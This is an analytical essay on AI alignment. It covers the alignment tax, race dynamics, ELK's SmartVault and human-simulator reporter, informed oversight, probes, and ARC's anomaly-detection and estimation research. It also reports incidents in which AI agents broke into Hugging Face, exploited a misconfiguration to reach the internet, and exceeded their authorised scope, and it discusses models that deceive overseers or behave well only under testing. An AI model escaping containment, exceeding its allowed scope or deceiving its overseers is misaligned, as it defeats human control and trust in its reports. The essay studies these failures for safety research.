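In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race argument predicts, since how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety now depended on how far ahead it was.

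Later in the year, safety problems did delay OpenAI's work. The company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September, it also paused the training of its strongest models, because a research model had exploited a mistake in the system's configuration to get partial access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause put the company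 at a real competitive disadvantage.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards and bring the model closer to human values. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continued, which made up for part of the delay.

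These decisions count against the claim that competing developers always skip costly safety work. Anthropic's delay is the better counterexample, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it and he announced it only eleven days after the company went public. OpenAI acted after failures that other organisations had already noticed or suffered. But each company gave up only days or weeks, once. Neither accepted a permanent expense, such as a model that always costs twice as much to run as its rivals' models.

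The year's evidence on coordination is much less encouraging. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, even at a cost. Six days later, subscribers to their products sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs think antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to slow down together, though they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the suit succeeds, companies could slow down only separately, which competitive pressure discourages.

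On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, they promised internal controls, a team to verify that the controls work, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

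CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments could make skipping basic checks more embarrassing. But the accord has no penalty for companies that break their promises, and it doesn't cover developers that never signed.

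### Making everyone pay

According to LessWrong's entry, Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with an alignment tax: developers and governments can be willing to bear it, or researchers can reduce it. A law could keep careful developers from falling behind by making all their competitors bear the tax too, including those unwilling to do so voluntarily.

Both Amodei and OpenAI's leaders asked for common rules in November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, lists Amodei's suggestions to Congress, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. By then, eleven weeks after his first essay on the subject, there were no new laws.

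David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would gain from rules their smaller rivals could not afford. He argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that makers of small custom models cannot. The falling-share calculation supports him on this point. A $5 million audit would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 500% to the cost of a $1 million model. A fixed cost is ideal by Christiano's criterion because it becomes trivial for the largest systems, but it adds the largest percentage to the cost of the smallest. Lawmakers could exempt small models, although safety advocates also worry about those, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

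Competitiveness would still matter even under a good law. The law would let developers in one country bear a larger alignment tax, but a rival abroad might still bear none. A scheme with a low alignment tax is also easier to write into law, because companies have less reason to oppose it.

### Alignment that pays for itself

Some alignment work makes a model more useful, so its alignment tax is negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size because, as Leike puts it, a base model isn't trying to help anyone. The race argument doesn't apply to such methods, since developers have every reason to adopt them.

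But this reply measures the tax against the wrong baseline. A developer who cares only about sales will also train a model to be helpful, so that training belongs in the unaligned benchmark and no longer counts as a negative tax. The remaining tax comes from work that customers don't notice or don't like, such as checking whether a model behaves well when nobody is watching.

Test scores can also make alignment look like it takes less extra work than it does. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks are highly correlated with general capability. A developer who trains a bigger model may therefore see its safety scores rise without doing any safety work beyond normal development.

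### Taxes on AI that does alignment research

A high tax may be acceptable if the aligned system never has to compete for customers. Leike applies this to AI systems that do alignment research. Suppose that, without a tax, the research needed for each new generation of AI would take computation worth 1% of the new system's development cost. A tax of 1,000% would raise this to only 11%. He thinks a system 10 or even 100 times as expensive to run could be acceptable for this purpose, depending on the numbers.

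If researchers instead need to find a solution only once, and it works for all later systems, its total cost, including the tax, just has to be less than the money people can raise before it is too late. Lowering the tax would then mostly save money, unless the cost without the tax were already close to that limit.

This is a strong reply for performance taxes, and it fits the temporary schemes Carlsmith has in mind, which have to last only until AI systems can do alignment research well. But it depends on the tax staying roughly constant. Leike warns that the taxes compound if each generation has a much higher tax than the last. In his example, if the tax rose from 1,000% to 10,000%, the research would cost 101% as much as developing the new system.

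The reply also doesn't address delay. An AI researcher that costs ten times as much may be worth the money, but if it arrives a year late, more capable systems may already be in use. If alignment research can't keep up with capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike expects to be a very difficult coordination problem.

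## Independence from human understanding

In 2018, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Its overseers can approve the design and see how it turns out, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, they permanently give up a large part of what the system could do. A scheme that doesn't depend on human understanding has to let overseers accept good designs and reject bad ones even when they can't follow the physics.

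Whether that is possible depends on what they fail to understand. A physicist who can't follow the argument may still be able to read the blueprints, and someone who can't read blueprints can still understand the sentence "this machine will contaminate the groundwater".

### What a scheme may ask people to understand

| What a person understands | In the case of the accelerator | May the scheme depend on it? |
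|---|---|---|
| The output | What the design consists of and how the machine would operate | No |
| The reasons for it | Why the physics favours this design over others | No |
| The internal computation | How the network arrived at the design | No |
| An answer about consequences | Whether the machine will work, and whether anyone will get hurt | Yes |
| A track record or a proof | How the system's earlier designs turned out, or what a proof guarantees | Yes |

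A scalable scheme should not rely on humans understanding even the system's output. When a system acts in the world, its output is a plan, and a plan with ten thousand steps can be as hard to follow as the reasoning behind it.

People need to understand much less to use an answer about consequences. The answer only has to be true and to use concepts they already have, such as whether the reactor leaks or the patient lives. Even if people don't understand the model, they still need such answers, because otherwise they would have no way to apply their own preferences to what the system does.

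Relying on a track record requires even less understanding, since someone can trust an adviser whose advice has always worked without understanding any of it. Christiano saw a problem with accepting an action merely because similar actions have worked. The system may know something its overseers don't, such as why the action only appeared to work. But he also thought an overseer could not ignore such evidence, because intelligent behaviour probably relies on many regularities that nobody can explain, and an overseer who rejected them all would be at a competitive disadvantage.

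A proof avoids some of this trouble, because a computer can check every step and people need to understand only the statement it proves. That statement still has to be about the right thing. A proof that an accelerator's warning lights will stay off does not show that its magnets are safe. Christiano has since worked on this approach, and the summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* mentions his research into a new proof system that could help solve alignment by explaining a model's behaviour.

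### The SmartVault

The AI system that guards a diamond, from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, lets one see how little an overseer can get by with. Christiano and colleagues call the building the SmartVault and describe its control system in four steps:

1. A predictor, which is a trained network, receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
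2. People watch the predicted footage and rate it. They often can't follow the actions, but they can see whether the diamond is on its pedestal.
3. Developers train another model to predict these ratings.
4. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage should get a high rating.

The people in this arrangement already give ratings without using the reasons, the internal computation or most of the output. They judge only how things will look on camera. If a sequence of actions lets a robber swap the diamond for a fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, the footage looks just as good as if the diamond were safe. A powerful search could find such sequences, and the ratings would not penalize them.

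Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, perhaps with some pointed at the others, but they don't want to rely on this. It may stop working once the system's plans are sophisticated enough, and nobody can say in advance when that will be. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor instead. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond while a thief carries the real one away, its computation must have taken the tampering into account. The paper says the model "knows" about the tampering only in this sense. The overseer could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan for which the answer is no, without finding out how the thief got in or what else the predictor has computed.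 The question is also easy to understand, because it concerns a physical object and doesn't require anyone to settle whether an AI system can lie or what it is trying to do.

We can be more confident that the predictor has the answer to some questions than to others. To predict a false picture, it has to represent whatever produces that picture, but it doesn't have to represent where the thief takes the diamond afterwards if the camera will never show it. So even a completely accurate report of what the predictor represents might not answer every question people care about. Detecting the tampering would still be enough to reject the plan.

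### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues suggest giving the predictor a second output, called a reporter, which answers questions instead of producing a video. The reporter uses the same part of the network as the video output to infer what is happening.

Developers can't train the reporter on the questions they most want to ask, because people would often get the answers wrong. They can start with easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and people can tell everything that happened from the footage and the actions. Some of these cases can include tampering, if it is clumsy enough for everyone to notice. Developers hope that a reporter trained on easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones. This is plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and putting its conclusions into words may be the simplest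 way to answer.

To see how this could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it. The two networks can have different variables. A person's might include the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

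Training could then produce either of two reporters:

- **The direct translator** takes the predictor's conclusions and converts them into a person's terms. It finds the point in space where the diamond is and reports which of the person's categories that point belongs to.
- **The human simulator** takes only the footage, including the predicted part, and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

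People write the training answers, so the answer marked correct is always what a person would believe. The developers chose easy cases in which people get things right, so the direct translator gives the same answer in all of them. A reporter that says what a person would believe therefore has the same training error as the direct translator, and the data doesn't favour either one. The two differ only when a plan would fool a person, which is when the overseer most needs the truth.

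Mistakes in the data make the problem worse because training then favours the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 of them wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels and scores 99.5%, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 100%. If training produces the human simulator, asking questions adds no protection, because the reporter calls the diamond safe whenever a person would think so. The search can again do well by fooling people.

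Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks probably don't reason with tidy Bayes nets. They reply that they want a training method that works in the worst case, so one consistent scenario in which a method fails is enough to reject it. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty any easier to train. This is a fair defence of their method, but it doesn't show how often training would go wrong, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. They do establish that even complete success on easy questions doesn't guarantee honest answers to hard ones, because the human simulator would answer correctly in every case people could check.

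The overseer of the SmartVault therefore needs the AI system's knowledge of the outcome but not its reasoning. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Proving that the diamond is safe involves the same difficulty, because someone must first define what "the diamond is safe" means in terms of the predictor's variables.

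### Inaccessible information

Christiano had written about the general problem the year before. He called a piece of information accessible if people can check it using other things they can check, or if the simplest model that gives them checkable answers would also give this answer correctly. He called everything else inaccessible. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible, because people can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may not be. The overseers of the particle accelerator need to know whether an argument is correct, but people can more easily find out whether it convinces them.

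Alex Flint, in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), illustrates the problem by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a model on the positions of the planets, and it predicts them very accurately. To learn what explains the motion, they also train the model to write an explanation. But they can't compare its explanation with the true laws, which nobody has discovered. They can only reward descriptions for being short and sounding plausible, and many such descriptions are false.

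Such training may produce what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which always gives the answer with the lowest penalty. That answer is usually the truth when people can check it, and otherwise whatever they will find most believable. The human simulator does much the same thing by predicting a person's beliefs.

One reader of Flint's reply questioned whether the model would have discovered Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers made good predictions with different theories. This is a reasonable doubt about the example, but it doesn't improve the overseers' position. A model that predicts well without the right theory can't give them a true explanation, and they still couldn't tell.

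Developers could try to avoid the problem by pursuing only goals that people can check. Christiano objects that this would be a serious handicap. He compares it to running a company entirely on experiments with easily measured results. The company would use up everything it didn't measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators. An AI system that took such things into account would do better than one that could not.

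Developers who restrict themselves to checkable facts may also fail the competitiveness requirement and leave the advantage to systems with worse goals. To look after people's interests, a system needs accurate answers to particular questions about how well things are going for them, and these answers may be inaccessible. A dangerous system, however, can have almost any long-term goal, as long as it can make good plans for it. Any estimate of how large the advantage would be is a guess, and Christiano left open how bad the problem would get and how soon.

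### Judging by behaviour alone

Flint reads all this as a fairly general and compelling argument against what he calls the black-box approach to design. In machine learning, developers set up a way to score candidates and search for one that scores well, without specifying how it should work. Flint points out that this would be odd in other industries, where a chopstick factory, for example, doesn't have one department that makes sticks of every shape and another that only scores them. He argues that to find out whether a model is honest, somebody has to look inside it and understand how it works. He would like developers to rely less on search and more on deliberate design, which is how people make aeroplanes and microwave ovens.

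Christiano replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and that there were no competitive designs to learn from. He thought design might catch up if AI systems did the designing, but he saw his job as preparing for the case where search remained dominant. Another commenter, who works on AI systems whose learning algorithm people write by hand and can read, reported that inaccessible information is still a very hard problem in such systems. Even if people understand every part of a system when they switch it on, it will later learn things that they may not be able to find.

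Flint's argument contains two claims. The first is that if an honest model and a dishonest one give the same answers wherever people can check, nobody can tell them apart by their answers alone. The two reporters support this claim, at least for the cases people can check. The second claim, that people have to understand the model's internals, conflicts with the third requirement, but it doesn't follow from the first. In the SmartVault, training connects the reporter to the predictor's internal computation, so the reporter uses that computation without any person reading it. If a method of this kind reliably produced the direct translator, the overseers would get honest answers without understanding any more of the network than before.

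### Well-meaning parts that do not see the whole

If people can't follow a very capable system, other AI systems could help them judge it. In Christiano's proposals, many copies of a weaker model work together, each on a small part of a problem. In the best-known version, which he called *Iterated amplification*, the group helps train a stronger model, and the process repeats. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, argues against the idea that such a group would be trustworthy because each member is.

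Yudkowsky argues that an agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that neither the person nor the system understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the system can, but he argues that if it orders a meal in Chinese, the person inside has no say in what arrives because they don't know anyone is ordering.

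Christiano described a group whose members each work for a single day, pass messages to one another and never see the overall picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and asked how it could invent Hessian-free optimization if each member started the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the end of it. This method trains neural networks using second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the error changes, without computing the full table of them. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no simple everyday metaphor. People can picture one second derivative as acceleration, but that isn't enough to design the method.

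The group might manage it by carrying out the steps of a larger program without understanding them. The intelligence that invents the method would then belong to the program. Kind and honest members would make no difference, even if they were free to depart from the rules, because they would not know whether the program was using the method to help or to harm. Alternatively, the group might search for whatever earns its members' approval. Yudkowsky expects a search much more intelligent than the members to find ways of manipulating them, which brings back the problem with the reward button.

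Christiano called these legitimate difficulties and mostly accepted Yudkowsky's account of them. But he said he was not arguing that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, such as a search for actions that win approval. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat.

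This reply answers the argument from composition well, but it doesn't prove that the second step is possible. The group has to become much more capable without running a powerful search or program of the kind Yudkowsky describes. Christiano granted this, and said the real disagreement was about how far people can break difficult thinking into small pieces. He proposed to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks, since inventing new algorithms was then far beyond machine learning. Such experiments could show that a group of limited agents can solve hard problems, but they would provide much less evidence about whether the members could have noticed and stopped a harmful use of the solution.

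Things can also go wrong without any harmful search. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers AI agents that do alignment research without trying to sabotage it. Because such research is hard to check, the results will contain undetected errors. The paper argues that even correct results could produce an overconfident assessment of safety if someone combines them incorrectly, and developers might then unknowingly deploy a misaligned system. Christiano's plan to keep out harmful optimization would not prevent this, because the mistake is in how the results are combined.

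Yudkowsky also doubted that more thinking would be enough. He imagined a network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training another network to imitate the result of a longer run would not produce unlimited improvement, because the network would have no outside signal of whether its moves were getting better. Christiano answered that people, even those with little time each, will eventually converge on good enough answers to their questions, but he offered no evidence for this in the exchange. The claim is more plausible for a group of able people who can spend years on a problem than for imitations of people who stop after a day. Yudkowsky readily accepted that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things.

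The SmartVault suggests a further reply to the example about Hessian-free optimization. Yudkowsky argues that because the members don't understand the method, they can't tell whether the system is using it for good or ill. The owner of the diamond doesn't understand the vault's machinery either, but an honest answer to one question would be enough for the owner to reject a bad plan. Members of the group could do the same if they had a direct translator that worked on the whole group, where the relevant knowledge might be spread over thousands of messages and not held by any single agent. Nobody in the 2018 exchange had such a translator, but Christiano had a proposal for something similar.

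### Informed oversight

The proposal is a reply to another of Yudkowsky's examples. A developer who asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can easily test whether it does, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else. It might also vary the activity of the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An AI system that exactly imitated a good person would not add such extras. Christiano agreed, but he thought exact imitation implausible and didn't want to rely on it. An imitation that merely passes for human when people inspect it could still do any harm that people can't detect.

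Christiano's alternative is informed oversight, in which a more intelligent agent oversees a less intelligent one and has access to its cognition. This access lets the overseer tell when the weaker agent intended an action's harmful side effect. The weaker agent could, for example, share its weights (the strengths of its network's connections) with another agent that generates explanations. Because the overseer is an AI system or a group of them, people don't have to follow the weaker agent's reasoning.

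Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A weak agent *A* produces an action *y* and receives a reward *B*(*y*) from a strong overseer *B*, who wants the action to have a high value *U*(*y*). The reward is an "efficient" estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to *A* if, roughly, *A* cannot predict how the estimate will be wrong. In that case, *A* maximizes *U*(*y*) by maximizing its reward.

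Suppose an honest design is worth 60 and the overseer values it at 60. A flawed design is worth −20, but the overseer misses the flaw and values it at 80. An agent that knows about the flaw will get a higher reward for the flawed design. The overseer can make this mistake even if it is much more intelligent than the agent in general, because it only has to lack one relevant fact that the agent knows.

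Christiano therefore wants the overseer to know everything the weaker agent knows about how good an action is. This is less than understanding everything the agent does, but it is still difficult. Gradient descent trains the agent on a huge amount of data, and the agent may learn patterns that it never states. The overseer can look at the same data, but Christiano thought it far from obvious how to guarantee that the overseer would learn the same things. Access to the agent's weights isn't enough, since the overseer also has to be able to interpret them.

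Cost is probably the lesser problem. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make a scheme uncompetitive. But an overseer doesn't have to check every action. If it costs ten times as much to run as the agent and checks one action in a hundred during training, it adds only about 10% to the cost of running the agent.

Even a perfectly informed overseer would miss some failures, because it can judge only the actions it sees. The second part of Christiano's plan covers situations that have not come up yet. The overseer would search for situations in which the agent is especially likely to do harm, look for a proof that it won't, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. Christiano had earlier suggested relying on track records instead. Developers would train perhaps a million predictors of human behaviour, hoping that at least one was faithful,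 and test them against real people wherever their predictions disagreed. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would cost a million times as much as a single predictor, and Christiano agreed that nobody could afford it. He knew of ways to reduce the cost, but had become pessimistic about the approach and more hopeful about verification and transparency.

Christiano considered both parts of the plan hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He wrote that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if Yudkowsky could convince him that either part was impossible. Both parts also need an overseer more intelligent than the agent. Christiano hoped to build up this overseer in stages, starting with people who oversee a weak system they can still understand. At later stages, people would depend on one AI system's report about another, and they would need some reason to think the report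 was true and not just believable.

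## Human understanding and interpretability compared

A scheme that works without human understanding can still depend heavily on what happens inside the model. Interpretability research has mostly involved people trying to make sense of a network. In the SmartVault example, by contrast, the reporter uses the predictor's internal computation, and the diamond's owner only has to understand the reporter's answer. Whether a scheme uses the model's internals is therefore a separate question from whether a person has to understand them.

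| | A person has to understand it | No person has to understand it |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme reads internals | Researchers trace circuits by hand | A small classifier or another AI system reads the internals and reports to a person |
| The scheme reads only what the model produces | A person reads the model's answers and chain of thought | Developers train on outputs that a program scores |

An alignment scheme that doesn't need humans to understand the model can't depend on circuit tracing or on a person reading the chain of thought, because both fail once people can't follow what the model is doing. It can use the other two methods, provided their signal stays correct.

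### Tracing circuits and scoring outputs

When a network processes an input, each unit computes a number, called an activation, from the activations in the layer before. Researchers who trace circuits look for activations that track something recognisable, such as whether a bracket is still open. They follow the strongest connections from those activations and guess what algorithm the connections carry out. They test the guess by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

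Understanding even tiny networks is slow. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on simple algorithmic tasks. *AlgZoo* says the field isn't close to fully understanding them, though its standard for full understanding is demanding. A model with a trillion parameters is about 700 million times larger than the largest of these.

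Training on outputs alone doesn't require humans to understand the model at all. A checker can score a program the model has written without anyone reading the program or looking at the model's activations. But passing the tests doesn't show that the program does nothing else, as Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example illustrates.

### Probes and AI readers

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Suppose developers want to know when a model is writing insecure code. They run the model on many examples of secure and insecure code, record a list of activations *h* for each, and fit a list of weights *w* so that the score *w*·*h* is high for the insecure ones. The probe can then score everything the model writes, using very little compute compared with running the model. The developers have to know what "insecure" means, but they don't have to understand how the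 model works.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes monitoring a model's activations as promising because they correspond to the model's own reasoning and the model has difficulty controlling them. If a stronger model writes code with a subtle vulnerability, a weaker model reviewing the code might miss it, or the stronger model might disguise it. A probe on the stronger model's activations could still detect that it was writing a vulnerability.

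The main worry is that a probe may fail on cases unlike its training examples. Developers usually have no examples of a capable model deliberately sabotaging code, so they must invent them. A probe that classifies the invented cases perfectly may have learned something about how people write fake sabotage. Anthropic sees early evidence that the approach may work but wants more research before developers rely on it in deployed systems.

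The labels are also a problem. A probe is a very small reporter, and labels written by people fit a human simulator at least as well as a direct translator. A simple probe can't compute what a reviewer would think on its own, which gives some protection. But a large language model may already represent what its readers believe, and the probe can then pick up that representation instead of the one its developers wanted.

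Another AI system can also read the activations and describe them in words, or use tools that do so. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested how much these tools help. They built CHIVE, a pipeline in which AI agents look for unexpected behaviour in language models and edit the prompt to find out what caused it. For example, if an agent suspects that a model gave odd advice because the user mentioned being a doctor, it can remove that detail and see whether the advice changes. Each explanation can then be scored against the results of such edits.

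Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these experiments no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This is disappointing because overseers most need an explanation to tell them what the model would do if things were different, and the experiments test exactly that. The result doesn't show whether such tools would catch a model that was hiding its reasons. In ordinary conversations, the transcript may already contain most of the useful clues.

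### Explanations that only a machine reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has the most ambitious plan for using a model's internals without anyone understanding them. Most interpretability researchers want a partial explanation that people can follow, whereas ARC wants a complete one, written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. ARC accepts that this explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

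The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes one use for such an explanation. Developers collect many cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. In the predictor's forecasts for these cases, millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras agree, and the diamond stays the same from frame to frame. Something in the network must produce this very specific pattern, and a formal account of how it does so, called π, gives the normal reason for seeing a diamond.

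When a new forecast shows a diamond, the software checks whether π still explains it. Suppose that, according to π, the image is stable because the cameras keep picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image is just as stable, but only because the robber made a good copy. This holds even if the copy matches the original atom for atom. The software would flag the forecast without anyone having to work out how the theft happened.

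This is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that the model had produced in an unusual way, even from an ordinary input. An ordinary anomaly detector flags unusual inputs. In ARC's notation, *f*(*x*) is some property of the model's output on input *x*, such as how safe the diamond looks, and E[*f*] is its average over the training cases. For a new input *x*\*, the detector would have to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that made *f* vary during training.

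ARC hoped the method would also expose a deceptive model. A predictor might give accurate forecasts during training only to survive until deployment, when it can start to lie. Its forecasts in training depend on its beliefs, but after deployment they also depend on its strategy, which is a different mechanism that the method should flag. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC concedes that this might not be enough if a shutdown would itself be catastrophic, or if nobody could tell what the right output was.

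The method relies on clean training cases, because a theft that nobody noticed would count as normal. It could also flag good behavior as abnormal if a more capable vault found a new and better way to protect the diamond. If people had to sort the good anomalies from the bad, the scheme would again need human understanding.

ARC suggested a simpler version that researchers could try first. Someone trains a model to behave normally except on trigger inputs, and the defender has to recognise a trigger when one arrives. That should be much easier than inspecting a model in advance to decide whether it has a trigger.

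Four years later, mechanistic anomaly detection has made little progress. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, speaking only for himself, says nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He still thinks it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but research on it is mostly on hold.

### Estimating how often a model will fail

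Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on a more definite problem, estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. Its paper *Competing with sampling* starts with a simple scheme. Developers build a detector *C* that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. They search for kinds of input that make the model *M* fail, and train *M* to minimize the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over inputs *x* of those kinds. A model smarter than the detector may fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem. But even a perfect detector would be hard to train against if catastrophes were rare, because developers would have to run the model an enormous number of times to see one.

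Knowing the structure of the computation can make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability that it reports one is 10⁻¹⁸. Developers would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to measure this directly, but only about three million to measure the three conditions separately. But the estimate depends on the explanation being right. If the first two conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

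These explanations are heuristic. They treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they aren't, and a better argument can later overturn the resulting estimate. ARC settled for them because nobody expects to prove much about a large trained network.

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. If someone estimates a network's average output by running 1/ε² random inputs through it, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. ARC conjectures that each type of network has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, if it is also given a suitable explanation that is at most about as long as the network itself. The estimator must be "mechanistic", which means it works from the network's structure without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

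Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation predicted an average of 0, and gave no reason for those 100 results, would instead estimate 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, which is almost 0. This is less perverse than it looks, because the sampler's estimate would be wrong in the same way for a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

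An explanation that just stated the average could pass without explaining anything, so the final version of the conjecture has the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the network. ARC does not require the estimator to verify the explanation. A second algorithm would build the explanation while the network trained, and any guarantee of accuracy would hold on average over training runs. People using the result would therefore be trusting that second algorithm.

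Building the explanation might take as much computation as training the network. ARC calls this a 100% alignment tax and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. ARC may be right, but overhead that grows in proportion to training fails Christiano's own test of competitiveness.

### Results so far

By the end of 2025, ARC had solved some problems about random mathematical objects and believed it had an algorithm for random networks. The full result came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies how to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights over random inputs. An MLP is a simple network where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.

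Their algorithm starts from a statistical description of the inputs and, without running any input through the network, estimates layer by layer the mean of each activation and how the activations vary together. Versions that use more compute also track patterns among three or four activations at a time. For networks of a fixed depth with *n* units in each layer, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version reaches a given small error ε in time proportional to *n*/ε², compared with *n*²/ε² for sampling.

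With 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time, most of which went to overheads that the researchers expect better engineering to remove.

The most important result for safety is that the algorithm's error stayed below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of including any such event.

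All this is progress on the stated problem, but the networks had random weights and so had learned nothing. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees weaken once the weights are no longer random. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms for networks with random weights. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the current methods break down as networks get deeper and calls methods for trained networks "remarkably hard".

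The estimator needs to know about the structure in a trained network, but ARC's researcher admits that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using such structure. He says continued failure here would be a huge red flag. A reader of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by a former member of the organisation, raises a more specific problem. An explanation has limited room, and the obvious way to use it is to explain why the model performs well. A hidden plan to deceive contributes nothing to performance in training, so the explanation might leave it out. ARC would have to ensure that the explanation covers the plan without covering everything else that doesn't affect performance. A commenter who has since rejoined ARC replied that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

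In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned in 2026 as executive director, describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists tend to assume. He thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so if gradient descent can produce a behaviour, something like gradient descent should be able to find an explanation for it. He thinks the second bet is less than 50% likely to hold, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

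### How far to rely on it

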